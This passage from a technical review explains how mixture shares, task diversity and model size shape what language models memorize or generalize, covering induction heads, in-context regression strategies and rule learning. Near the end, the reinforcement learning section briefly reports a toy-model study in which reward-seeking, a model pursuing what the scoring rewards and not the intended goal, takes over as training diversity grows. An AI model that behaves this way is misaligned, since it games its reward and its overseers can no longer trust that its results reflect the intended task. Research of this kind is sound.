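Subsampling keeps the source's share of the mix the same but includes fewer of its facts. Suppose a source has a million equally common facts, its threshold is 25%, and the developer can give it only 10% of the mix. Keeping half the facts doubles the frequency of each, which lowers the threshold to 14.3%, still too high. Keeping 300,000 lowers it to 9.1%, and the model can now learn up to 300,000 facts instead of almost none. Keeping only 100,000 would leave a wider margin, but the model could then learn at most 100,000.

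Compact rewriting states the same facts in fewer words. Shortening a 60-token biography to a 15-token list lets the same number of tokens hold four times as many biographies. Gu and colleagues add the compact versions to the originals instead of replacing them. In the example, giving three quarters of the source's tokens to compact versions makes each fact 3.25 times as frequent and lowers the threshold to 9.3%, just under the available 10%. The model still needs enough capacity for all million facts, and it trains on less of the ordinary prose in which people state them.

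Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, also found that a model can memorize more facts when some are left out of its training data. When the data contain more facts than a model can hold, it recalls fewer than its capacity allows, especially if some facts are much more common than others. They used the training loss to decide which data to keep, aiming to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million weights memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on all the data.

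Two plans with the same shares can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, depending on how someone prepared the files.

### Evidence from rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) reached a similar condition from a different starting point in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. In their simplified setting, a model learns many regression tasks at once, and each task consists of features of varying strength. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by how often its task appears. They proved that the best model with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest utility.

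Suppose the common tasks have features with utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A rare task makes up 1% of the data and has one feature of strength 6, so its utility is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. A model with room for three features learns the top three common ones and nothing about the rare task. A model with room for four also learns the rare feature, which displaces the common one with utility 0.05. The smaller model could represent the rare task if it had nothing else to learn.

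This gives the same exponent as the biographies. If the utilities of the common features fall as j^(−α), where j is a feature's rank, the loss from the features left out falls as N^(−(α − 1)), so a in the notation above is α − 1. The weakest feature that the model keeps has a utility proportional to N^(−α), which is N^(−(a + 1)). The model learns a rare task only if the task's utility is higher than that feature's, so the frequency the task needs falls with the same power of size.

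Huang and colleagues also withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied it in a concentrated batch. Small models learned some of it from each batch and lost it as training on the common tasks resumed, while larger models kept more and built on it. This could explain why longer training helped so little with the biographies at a share of 0.2. Doubling the number of encounters doesn't help if the model forgets what it learned from each one before the next.

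They then pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on a large general text collection, with entirely new tasks inserted at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. This is good evidence that sources compete in something close to real pretraining, but it doesn't test whether a threshold measured on small models predicts the threshold for a large one.

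### A threshold that capacity may not explain

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) challenges the capacity explanation. Dong, an independent researcher, continued training Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, and checked for induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. In the model with 70 million weights, none of the 12 runs developed them when repeated passages made up a share of 0.26 or less, but four of five runs did at 0.28. At a share of 0.20, using eight times as many tokens per update made no difference.

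The behavior resembles that of the biographies, but Dong attributes it to the speed of learning. An induction head works only when several parts of the network are aligned, and having only some of them in place reduces loss little or not at all. Meanwhile, training on the rest of the mixture keeps disrupting the alignment. When the source's share of the mixture is too small, this disruption outpaces the progress, so the parts never align.

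To find out what the rest of the mixture has to contain for a threshold to appear, Dong diluted the same task with three kinds of material in small models:

- Random tokens produced no threshold.
- A single copying skill, which the model mastered within about 100 steps, produced none either.
- A family of 24 copying skills, more than the model had attention heads, did produce one.

Dong takes this to mean that a source's share matters only relative to material the model is still learning from. This helps forecasters but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Extra capacity doesn't improve performance on random tokens or a skill already mastered, so v is zero and the capacity theory also predicts no threshold.

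The threshold share fell less with model size than the exponent measured on biographies would predict. As the models grew from 70 to 410 million weights, it fell from 0.27 to about 0.17, while that exponent would have put it at about 0.05. Dong fits an exponent of 0.26, applied to the share itself, but notes that it rests on only three model sizes. With this exponent, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 20% at 700 million weights to 11% at 7 billion, rather than to 1.7%.

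An induction circuit is small, whereas a million biographies need a lot of storage, so the two thresholds may well have different causes. It is safest to apply an exponent measured on facts only to facts. A developer who wants to forecast when a model will acquire a procedure should measure that procedure's threshold at several model sizes. The slope calculation of Gu and colleagues is also a procedure, and it would be useful to know which of the two exponents it follows.

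Dong's experiments also show that the threshold depends on timing. A 70-million-weight model that had first trained on plain text for 3,600 steps did not develop induction heads in 4,400 further steps, even when the repeated passages made up half the mixture. It needed a share of about 71% to regain the ability to learn them. In the small models, a circuit formed at a share of 25% survived in all eight runs after the share dropped to 2%, in five of eight at 0.5%, and in none when the source was removed. A threshold measured with constant shares is therefore unreliable for developers who plan to introduce a source late or phase one out. The samples are small, and the largest model in the threshold comparison had 410 million weights.

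### Sources with common and rare facts

The jump in the biography experiments was sharp partly because every fact was equally common. Real sources mix famous facts with obscure ones, and each fact has its own threshold.

Suppose instead that a fact's frequency is proportional to 1/k, where k is its rank. The model stores the facts for which (r/(1 − r)) × p exceeds v, so the number it stores is proportional to the odds, r/(1 − r). Raising the share from 10% to 20% raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.25, so the model stores 2.25 times as many facts. A graph of total recall against share would show no jump, just as the sudden gains in Dai and Zheng's theory add up to a smooth loss curve. In that theory, domains share their most common skills and differ mainly in the rare ones. A model can then learn a source's grammar and common vocabulary from the web, so its loss on that source can be fairly low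 even if it has learned none of the source's specialized facts.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, found a smooth relationship of this kind in real training data. They searched the training collections of 24 models, with 14 million to 176 billion weights, for 12,671 facts, and calculated a predictor for each from

I = P(s,o) × log[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s) is the fraction of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the fraction that mention the answer, and P(s,o) the fraction that mention both. The formula rewards frequent facts but penalizes common words. By this measure, the location of Nvidia's headquarters should be easier to learn than that of Apple's, because "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts. They took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and raised it to the power 1 + 1/log(number of weights).

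For models with over a billion weights, a linear fit on this predictor explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy. A developer can compute the predictor for a planned mixture before training, which makes it one of the more practical tools. However, the test used existing models, not new mixtures. The predictor also adjusts very little for model size. For a fact with a rescaled value of 0.5, it rises only from 0.486 for the smallest model to 0.491 for the largest. It is therefore much better suited to predicting which facts a model will recall than how the threshold will move as the model grows.

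A test that measures only recall can also miss a model's failure to tell true claims from false ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for facts that follow no rule and are rare among the plausible alternatives. If a model's confidence scores carry at most R nats of information per fact (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the model accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones. That fraction is 13.5% at two nats per fact and 0.7% at five. A test near a threshold should therefore include false statements about the same people or places.

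Xu and colleagues also showed that learning rules can compete with storing facts, even within one source. Adding facts that a model could derive from others did not necessarily help it memorize the rest, and more complex rules could increase the capacity it needed. This conflict was weaker in larger models. The threshold for learning reference tables may therefore be higher when the source also contains textbook explanations.

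For the hypothetical plan to double the share of code, these results favor forecasting by how often each fact appears instead of by source. Repeating the existing files could lift the description of the library function over a threshold, but adding new files would not make that description more frequent. The cut in web text makes every web fact 12.5% rarer. If the threshold doesn't move, facts that were less than about 14% above it are at risk. Under the 1/k pattern, these make up one in eight of the web facts that the model would otherwise have recalled. To check this, the developer can group test questions by how often their answers appear in the planned data and compare each group's recall across the proxy runs.

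## When a model moves from a general strategy to a specialized one

A model can change how it solves a source's problems even after it has begun to learn from that source. Researchers have studied such changes most closely in artificial settings where they know both the best general strategy and the best specialized one. That work has produced an equation for when a model moves from the general strategy to the specialized one.

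### Two ways to predict a line

Goddard and colleagues' experiments with caps of a sphere used in-context linear regression, in which a model infers a rule of the form y = w·x plus random noise from the examples in its prompt. Each task is a value of w, and the experiments varied how different the tasks were from one another. Raventós, Paul and colleagues had already varied the number of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023).

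Each training prompt used one task from a set fixed before training began. The inputs and noise were new each time, so the model saw the same tasks repeatedly but never the same prompt twice.

The specialized predictor checks how well each training task fits the examples in the prompt. It then averages the tasks' rules, giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−total squared error / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower expected error on the training tasks. The general predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the rule as

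w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary line fitting with a slight pull toward zero. It uses no information about the training tasks, and it is the best method for new tasks drawn from the same bell curve as the training set.

Suppose that each rule is a single slope, that the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and that σ² is 0.25.

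| Prompt | Specialized estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One example from the familiar slope 1 (x = 1, y = 0.8) | 0.997 | 0.64 |
| Ten examples from a new slope of 0.5 (each x = 1, y = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The specialized predictor can identify a familiar slope from one example, but it can't learn a new one. In the bottom row, a slope of 1 misses each output by 0.5 and a slope of −1 misses it by 1.5. After ten examples, the weight on slope 1 is about e^40 times the weight on slope −1, and more examples would increase that ratio even though slope 1 is wrong.

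### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts, each with up to 16 examples of a rule defined by eight numbers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the specialized predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and the model did much better on new tasks than the specialized predictor would have.

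The model learned ridge regression, which was surprising because training is supposed to lower the loss, and ridge regression has a higher training loss than the specialized predictor for any finite number of tasks.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the model more prompts without adding tasks. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra prompts moved the model closer to the specialized predictor below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. The threshold was in the same place whether they added prompts by training for more steps or by using more prompts per step.

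This definition depends on which strategy a model is moving toward, which can differ from the one it currently uses. A model trained on a few thousand tasks may do well on new tasks while still moving toward the specialized strategy. A forecaster should therefore run the diagnostic test on several checkpoints, since a single good score can hide the trend.

The threshold also varies with the model and the training settings. It was only about 2,900 tasks for a transformer with half as many layers and half the width. Adding layers, widening the model, or using longer rules raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, lowered it. Knowing the number of tasks in a planned mixture is therefore not enough to make a forecast.

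### General first, specialized later

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights throughout training. They trained the models on sets of one to 32,768 tasks, and on one set with an unlimited number of tasks.

| Training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 16 | To the specialized strategy, with at most a partial move toward the general one |
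| 16 to 128 | General first, specialized by the end |
| 182 and 256 | Toward the general strategy, then part of the way back |
| 362 or more | General to the end of training |

Researchers call the pattern in the second row transient generalization. Singh and colleagues had described it in 2023 in models that labeled handwritten characters. The models first learned to read labels from the prompt and later relied on memorized ones. In the regression experiments, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose, although the data and the training procedure stayed the same.

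A short proxy run is risky in this situation because it may stop while the model is still using a general strategy. A forecast based on that run would then wrongly predict a general strategy for a target run that ends up specialized, even if the proxy matched the target's data mixture, tasks and model size.

Carroll and colleagues also detected the change without using the formulas for the two predictors. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which measurements vary most, to every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 prompts. The second-strongest direction closely tracked the difference between the two predictors. The technique could still be valuable for text, although the two strongest directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation and finding them required models trained on many different numbers of tasks.

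### Better predictions against greater complexity

Two facts need explaining: models adopt the general strategy although the specialized one has a lower training loss, and they later abandon it. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose measure of relative distance places a model between the two strategies, explain both with a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the trained model's output as a weighted average,

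prediction = p × specialized + (1 − p) × general

and derive the weight p from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating odds in light of evidence. The odds of the specialized predictor after training equal its odds before training multiplied by how much better it fits the data. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum of two terms, one for the evidence and one for the starting odds.

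If the specialized predictor's loss on the training data is lower than the general predictor's by an average of ΔL per prompt, the evidence from N prompts would add N × ΔL to an ideal learner's log-odds in favor of the specialized predictor.

Neural networks learn less efficiently than that, and their progress slows. Under the usual scaling law, the excess loss at step n is about A/n^α. Its sum over N steps is proportional to N^(1−α), so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

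The starting odds reflect a well-known tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions first. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements it. K cannot be computed exactly, so they estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several ordinary compression programs and taking the smallest result. The specialized predictor must store every training task, so its K grows with the number of tasks, while the general predictor's K stays the same. The exponent β accounts for the difference between how long a program is and how hard it is to implement in a transformer.

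Putting the terms together gives

log-odds of the specialized strategy = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here N is the number of training steps and D is the number of training tasks, unlike in the scaling laws for loss, where they stood for weights and tokens. The last term is shorthand for ln 2 times the difference between the two values of K^β.

Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model uses the general strategy. The evidence grows with every step while the complexity term stays fixed, so the model eventually switches to the specialized strategy. Adding tasks delays the switch by increasing ΔK, because there is more to store, and by reducing ΔL, because an average over thousands of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression.

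The weight p is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so the two strategies have equal weight when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the switching time:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

### Calculating the switching time

Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 40 and γΔL is 0.02. The ratio is 40/0.02 = 2,000, and the exponent 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2, so the switch comes after 2,000² = 4 million steps. Now suppose a more diverse set of tasks raises the complexity term to 60 and lowers γΔL to 0.01. The ratio triples to 6,000, so the switch takes nine times as many steps, or 36 million.

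A developer who planned to train for 10 million steps would therefore get a specialized model from the original tasks and a general one from the more diverse set. Under this equation, the threshold number of tasks is the one at which the switching time equals the length of the run, so longer runs have higher thresholds.

The switch itself is fast. With the original tasks, the weight on the specialized strategy changes as follows:

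| Training steps | Log-odds | Weight on the specialized strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −20 | Almost 0 |
| 3 million | −5.4 | 0.5% |
| 3.6 million | −2.1 | 11% |
| 4 million | 0 | 50% |
| 4.4 million | 2.0 | 88% |
| 5 million | 4.7 | 99% |

Three quarters of the way to the switch, a diagnostic test would show almost nothing unusual, and a curve fitted to the test scores so far would predict no change. The log-odds rise steadily throughout, but a developer can't measure them while the specialized strategy's weight is too small to distinguish from ordinary error.

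The equation also suggests how the invented plan to double the share of code could lead to opposite results. Suppose the original mixture provides 3 million steps of practice on programming tasks, and either version of the plan provides 6 million, with twice as many tasks if the files are new. Using the values from the two examples above:

| | Before | Doubled, same files | Doubled, new files |
|---|---|---|---|
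| Steps on programming tasks | 3 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Complexity term | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| γΔL | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds of the specialized strategy | −5.4 | 9.0 | −35.5 |
| Strategy | General | Specialized | General |

This illustration goes beyond what anyone has tested. It assumes that the rest of the mixture has no effect on how the model learns programming tasks, although the experiments with biographies and web text showed that sources compete. In the regression experiments, a repeated task always came with new examples. Repeating files word for word would probably favor memorization even more.

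### How well the equation fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on linear regression, drawing balls from urns, and a classification task similar to labeling characters. They estimated α, β and γ by fitting the equation's predictions to those of trained transformers at some combinations of training time and task count, then checked its predictions at the other combinations. Each fit covered checkpoints from 11 training runs with only these three constants. An earlier method, which estimates the strategies' weights separately at every checkpoint, would have needed more than 900 constants in many of these cases.

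They repeated this for 72 maps, each showing how the strategy depends on training time and the number of tasks for one configuration. In linear regression, the average R² between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. In all three settings, the calculated weight p also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the measured relative distance, although they had not fitted it to that measure.

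These fits are very good for so few constants, and they support the equation's main prediction, that the switching time grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In the test of this prediction, however, the last two observed switches did not follow the curve, and the models moved toward memorization more slowly than expected.

The switching time is also sensitive to α. In the first example, with the other values fixed, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the switch from 4 million steps to 1 million, and raising it to 0.55 moves it to about 22 million. In a real fit, a change in γ would offset much of this within the range of the data. Beyond that range, small errors in α could easily make the predicted time several times too large or too small.

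Results from Raventós and colleagues show that extrapolating such times can produce wrong forecasts. They recorded the step at which each of their smaller models came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. For up to 1,024 tasks, this step grew in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks multiplied it by 1.9. Extrapolating this trend to more tasks would have predicted that the models would turn away before training ended at 2 million steps, but they kept moving closer to ridge regression until the end.

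The power of 0.47 is compatible with the faster growth found by Wurgaft and colleagues. The turning point marks when the model starts to move away from the general strategy, and N* marks the middle of that move, so the move could start only slightly later and take much longer. If so, the turning point is a useful early warning.

Widening the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, between the attention layers) also made models memorize more. In the fitted equation, this corresponds to a smaller β, which fell exponentially as width increased. In the first example, if a wider model reduced the complexity term from 40 to 30, the switch would come after 2.25 million steps instead of 4 million. The effect of width agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger models. A small proxy model could therefore remain general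 in conditions where the target model would specialize.

### Complexity measured in the weights

Carroll and colleagues arrived at a similar trade-off using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. They measure the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of weights that the solution constrains. If many weights could change without raising the loss, the coefficient is low and the solution is simple.

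To estimate the coefficient, they sampled random changes to a trained model's weights and calculated the average rise in loss. A solution whose loss rises little gets a low coefficient.

In this theory, the log-odds of the specialized solution after n training examples are approximately

n × Δℓ − Δλ × log n

where Δℓ is the amount by which its loss is lower and Δλ is the amount by which its coefficient is higher. The theory is about ideal Bayesian learning rather than the step-by-step procedure that trains a neural network. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the formula only to explain the general pattern.

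Whether a model starts out general, and for how long, depends on the number of tasks. With very few tasks, the specialized solution should have both lower loss and lower complexity, so the model goes straight to it. With an intermediate number, the specialized solution is more accurate but more complex, and the model is general for a while. With many tasks, the specialized solution is only slightly more accurate but much more complex, so the model should remain general for a very long time.

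The measurements mostly supported this. The coefficient of specialized models rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the general models at about the point where transient generalization began. Above 32 tasks, the coefficient unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that those models only approximated the specialized predictor.

Taken literally, the two equations differ in how strongly the switching time depends on the gap in loss, Δℓ. If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 20, the formula of Carroll and colleagues puts the switch at about 20,000 examples. Halving Δℓ moves it to about 43,000, slightly more than double. In the equation of Wurgaft and colleagues, with α at 0.5, halving Δℓ quadruples the switching time. An experiment that varied the gap while keeping complexity roughly constant could test which equation is more accurate.

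The estimate based on file compression is more practical for forecasting because a researcher can calculate it before training, using only a description of each strategy. The local learning coefficient depends on the architecture and requires a trained model.

Neither version covers every change of strategy. In "grokking", a model memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general method, as small transformers have done with modular arithmetic. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not explain shifts toward a simpler solution at equal loss. A forecaster who assumed longer training always leads to specialization would be wrong in such cases.

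### Why specialization stops above a threshold

Both equations imply that a model will always specialize in the end. The evidence for the specialized strategy keeps growing, and no fixed or slowly growing penalty can hold it back forever. Yet the models that Carroll and colleagues trained on 362 or more tasks stayed general until the end of training. They list several possible reasons:

- The models may have been too small to store so many tasks.
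- The runs may have been too short.
- The networks may have lost some of their ability to change as training went on.
- Ordinary training may differ from Bayesian learning in some way that matters here.

They reached no firm conclusion.

Wurgaft and colleagues favor the time-based explanation. In their urn experiments, models trained on many tasks kept moving toward the specialized predictor, though very slowly, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported for regression. If the two predictors are nearly identical, ΔL is close to zero and the switching time can exceed any run a developer could afford.

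Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for a capacity limit instead. They trained each model on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which generate random sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of probabilities. A general model counts how often each symbol has followed the current one earlier in the prompt. A specialized model identifies the chain that produced the prompt and retrieves that chain's table from memory.

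They found two thresholds in the number of chains:

| Training chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorizes without first learning to count pairs of symbols |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The model learns to count pairs, then memorizes |
| More than about 7,000 | The model counts pairs for as long as training continues |

### A race between circuits

The lower threshold comes from a race between two circuits, groups of components inside the network that carry out different computations. The general circuit is an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and it takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. The other circuit memorizes the chains, which takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the training signal and suppresses the other, even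 if the other would eventually have been more accurate.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by separately changing how fast the model learned each circuit. Slowing the general circuit's learning, without altering the network's architecture, roughly doubled the lower threshold. Telling the model directly which chain it was seeing sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold. With 94 chains, right at the threshold, some runs developed the general circuit early and others never did, depending on the seed.

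The upper threshold reflects how much information the network can store and retrieve. The memorizing circuit compresses the prompt into a list of numbers that identifies the chain, and later layers convert this list into the chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied the list from one prompt into the processing of another, the model made predictions for the chain that had produced the first prompt. This is strong evidence that the specialized strategy differs from the general one in its internal computation, not just in its score.

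In a simplified version of this circuit, removing one layer from the part that converts the list into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. Adding a layer to the part that produces the list barely changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving the stored tables, with recognizing the chain comparatively easy.

Nobody can observe that a model will never memorize, so Gibson and colleagues had to extrapolate the upper threshold. They measured how long models remained general and found that this time grew in proportion to

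1 / (7,000 − K)²

where K is now the number of chains. Going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains halves the distance to the threshold and makes the general period four times as long. At 6,125 chains it is 16 times as long. They also estimated what fraction of the chains each model would eventually memorize. That fraction fell as the number of chains grew, and it would reach zero at about 5,000. The two estimates agree only roughly, but both point to a finite limit.

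### Where the explanations disagree

A long enough run with many tasks would distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 chains is still general. A real capacity limit would keep it general through ten times as much training, whereas if the explanation of Wurgaft and colleagues is right, the model should be moving toward memorization, however slowly. But a very slow change looks like no change in any run of reasonable length, so measuring the trend would require precise tests at widely spaced checkpoints.

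Changing how fast the circuits learn is a more practical test. Slowing the general circuit doesn't change the losses or program lengths of the two ideal predictors, so only the fitted constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' equation could account for the effect. In a race between the circuits, a change in speed should move the threshold directly, and it did. Constants fitted under the old settings may therefore not apply when a developer changes the learning rate along with the mixture.

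Some experiments can't separate the trade-off explanation from the capacity explanation. Both lead us to expect that larger models will memorize more, either because complexity is less of a disadvantage for them or because they can store more. The explanations may also apply to different parts of the range. Competition between circuits determines whether a model adopts a general strategy at all, the trade-off describes well when it moves to a specialized one, and capacity may determine whether it ever does. Gibson and colleagues argue that competition between circuits and limited capacity explain different transitions, which would reconcile earlier studies that each supported only one of them.

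### What these results forecast

Wurgaft and colleagues' equation is the closest thing so far to a formula for predicting a switch. It has one term for training time and two for the diversity of the data. It predicts when in training the switch will happen, and its predictions matched the results in conditions that they had left out of the fit. However, it differs in several ways from a forecast that a developer could make before a target run.

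Its constants come from already trained models. A developer could fit them on proxy runs, but β changes with width, and the proxies would normally be smaller than the target. Extrapolating β from several widths might work, since it declined along a regular curve. The developer would then depend on two extrapolations, one in model size and one in training time.

The researchers also knew both strategies in advance. Calculating ΔL requires each strategy's exact predictions, and calculating ΔK requires a program that implements each strategy. For the reversed film reviews, nobody can write either program. Even in the artificial settings, two predictors were enough only because Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where no others mattered for long. The Markov chains already involve four strategies, since a model can use single symbols or pairs and can memorize or generalize. The fit also covers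 predictions only for the kinds of sequences seen in training, while developers worry most about behavior on new kinds.

Finally, the training data were artificial. Every prompt contained the same kind of problem and every task was equally common, so the data had no separate domains with shares that could be changed. In a real mixture, a model could specialize early on common tasks while still using the general strategy on rare ones, so there might be no single switching time. Chan and colleagues found that skewed data can support both strategies at once, which is a reason to expect this.

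Some theories avoid fitting constants to trained models, but they describe a much simpler network. Letey and colleagues derived a formula that gives the error of their simplified one-layer transformer from the number and spread of the tasks, the length of the prompts and the amount of training data. They also took from it a measure of how well the training tasks match the test tasks, and this measure predicted how well ordinary transformers would do at regression. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training dynamics of a similar one-layer model. For a given dataset, their equations give the training and test error at every moment of training.

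These are true forecasts, because the calculation needs only the data and the settings. But in the model that Bai and Huang solved, the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so it has no separate minima for different circuits. The model can show when memorization begins to hurt performance on new tasks, but not competition between circuits like that in the Markov chain experiments.

Gibson and colleagues' analysis of the induction head falls between these approaches. They reduced the transformer to a few important weights and used the statistics of the data to calculate how long the general circuit would take to form. They predicted that this time would grow in proportion to the length of the training sequences divided by the logarithm of that length, so doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 symbols should multiply the time by 1.8. A transformer with a slightly simplified architecture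 followed this rule. The theory did not capture the effects of more advanced training procedures and ways of encoding position, which most large models use.

For now, a developer can use these results mainly to choose what to measure. The risk of specialization goes up if the planned change repeats existing tasks, lengthens the run or enlarges the model, and goes down if it adds new tasks. Testing proxy runs with different numbers of tasks, at several points in training, would show whether the models are approaching the general strategy or have begun to move away from it. It is much easier to predict whether a change raises or lowers the risk than to predict the step at which the target model will switch to the specialized strategy.

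### Varied environments in reinforcement learning

A related idea appears in research on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for success. Each type of task, together with its scoring, is called an environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during this training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

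In reinforcement learning, adding environments likely favors general strategies because they earn reward in every environment, while a trick that works in only one becomes a smaller part of the training signal. In pretraining, by contrast, diversity favors the general strategy because storing every task takes a lot of the model's capacity.

The general strategy can also be one that developers would rather avoid. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can work out what the scoring rewards and aim for that instead of the intended goal. *Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model in which greater diversity makes this reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it is rare at the start. When diversity and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. If reward-seeking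 needed four times as much diversity to take over when it started ten times rarer, it would need about 16 times as much when it started 100 times rarer. As with the number of tasks in pretraining, a developer could use such a line to calculate the effect of a planned change in diversity, but only after measuring where the line lies for models and environments like the ones in the plan.

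## Why the same mixture can produce different strategies

A mixture can make a strategy more or less likely without determining which one a particular run will end with. At the lower threshold in Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain experiments, for example, the outcome depended on the seed. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation doesn't capture this variation, because it gives a single switching time for each set of training conditions.

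### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial English. One task was to turn statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the sentence-structure rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

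In the second task, tense inflection, the model had to put a past-tense sentence into the present. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled," a model writes "smile" if it matches the verb to the nearest noun and "smiles" if it matches the verb to the subject.

In both tasks, the two rules gave the same answer on every training example. The diagnostic test used sentences on which only the sentence-structure rule is right, so a model scores 100% if it always applies that rule and 0% if it always applies the word-order rule. The sentence-structure rule is therefore the general strategy here.

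The rule the models learned depended heavily on center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here." To predict "are", a model has to use the subject "keys", several words back. In right-branching sentences, no clause separates the subject from its verb, so nearby words are usually enough.

Qin and colleagues kept center-embedded sentences out of the question task because such questions would have revealed the correct rule. They put these sentences in a side task in which the model repeated a statement. When the training data had no side task, or only right-branching statements to repeat, none of 50 seeds learned the sentence-structure rule for questions. When the data included center-embedded statements to repeat, the models strongly favored that rule. One kind of text can evidently change a model's strategy on problems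 that the text doesn't contain, so a developer who adds code may need to test the model's strategies for reading film reviews as well as for programming.

In the tense inflection experiments, the share of center-embedded sentences ranged from 5% to 95%, while the total number of sentences stayed the same. At 5%, most of the 50 seeds scored below chance on unfamiliar right-branching sentences and about chance on center-embedded ones. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. Every run at every share was perfect on familiar sentences, so an ordinary test on them would have shown no difference between the models.

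### Stable and unstable runs

Many runs never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on unfamiliar sentences swung up and down during training, although the training loss and the accuracy on familiar sentences were steady. To measure this, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation,

TV = (1/T) × Σ |accuracy at checkpoint t − accuracy at checkpoint t − 1|

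where T is the number of checkpoints. This is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next, in either direction. Their runs lasted 300,000 steps, or 150 checkpoints. A run that climbed steadily from 0% to 100% would have a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a total variation of about 60.

They then trained models with 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of right-branching and center-embedded statements. On every mixture, the stable runs scored either 100% or 0% on unfamiliar questions by the end of training. Mixtures dominated by one kind of sentence usually led models to learn the corresponding rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, the stable runs split between the two rules. More balanced mixtures also produced more unstable runs.

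Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements (500 of 50,000) with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the sentence-structure rule. When only 1% of the statements were center-embedded, models consistently scored 0%. Removing that last 1% raised the score to about 25%, roughly chance, because the models no longer learned either rule. Runs with shares 12.5 percentage points apart, like those Ye and colleagues used to fit their mixing law, would have missed both changes.

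Training can be stable even when the model has not learned a rule. In another set of experiments, Qin and colleagues made all the statements center-embedded and varied the number of distinct sentence structures among them. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models applied the sentence-structure rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the sentence-structure rule. A developer who measured only total variation could not distinguish the first group from the last.

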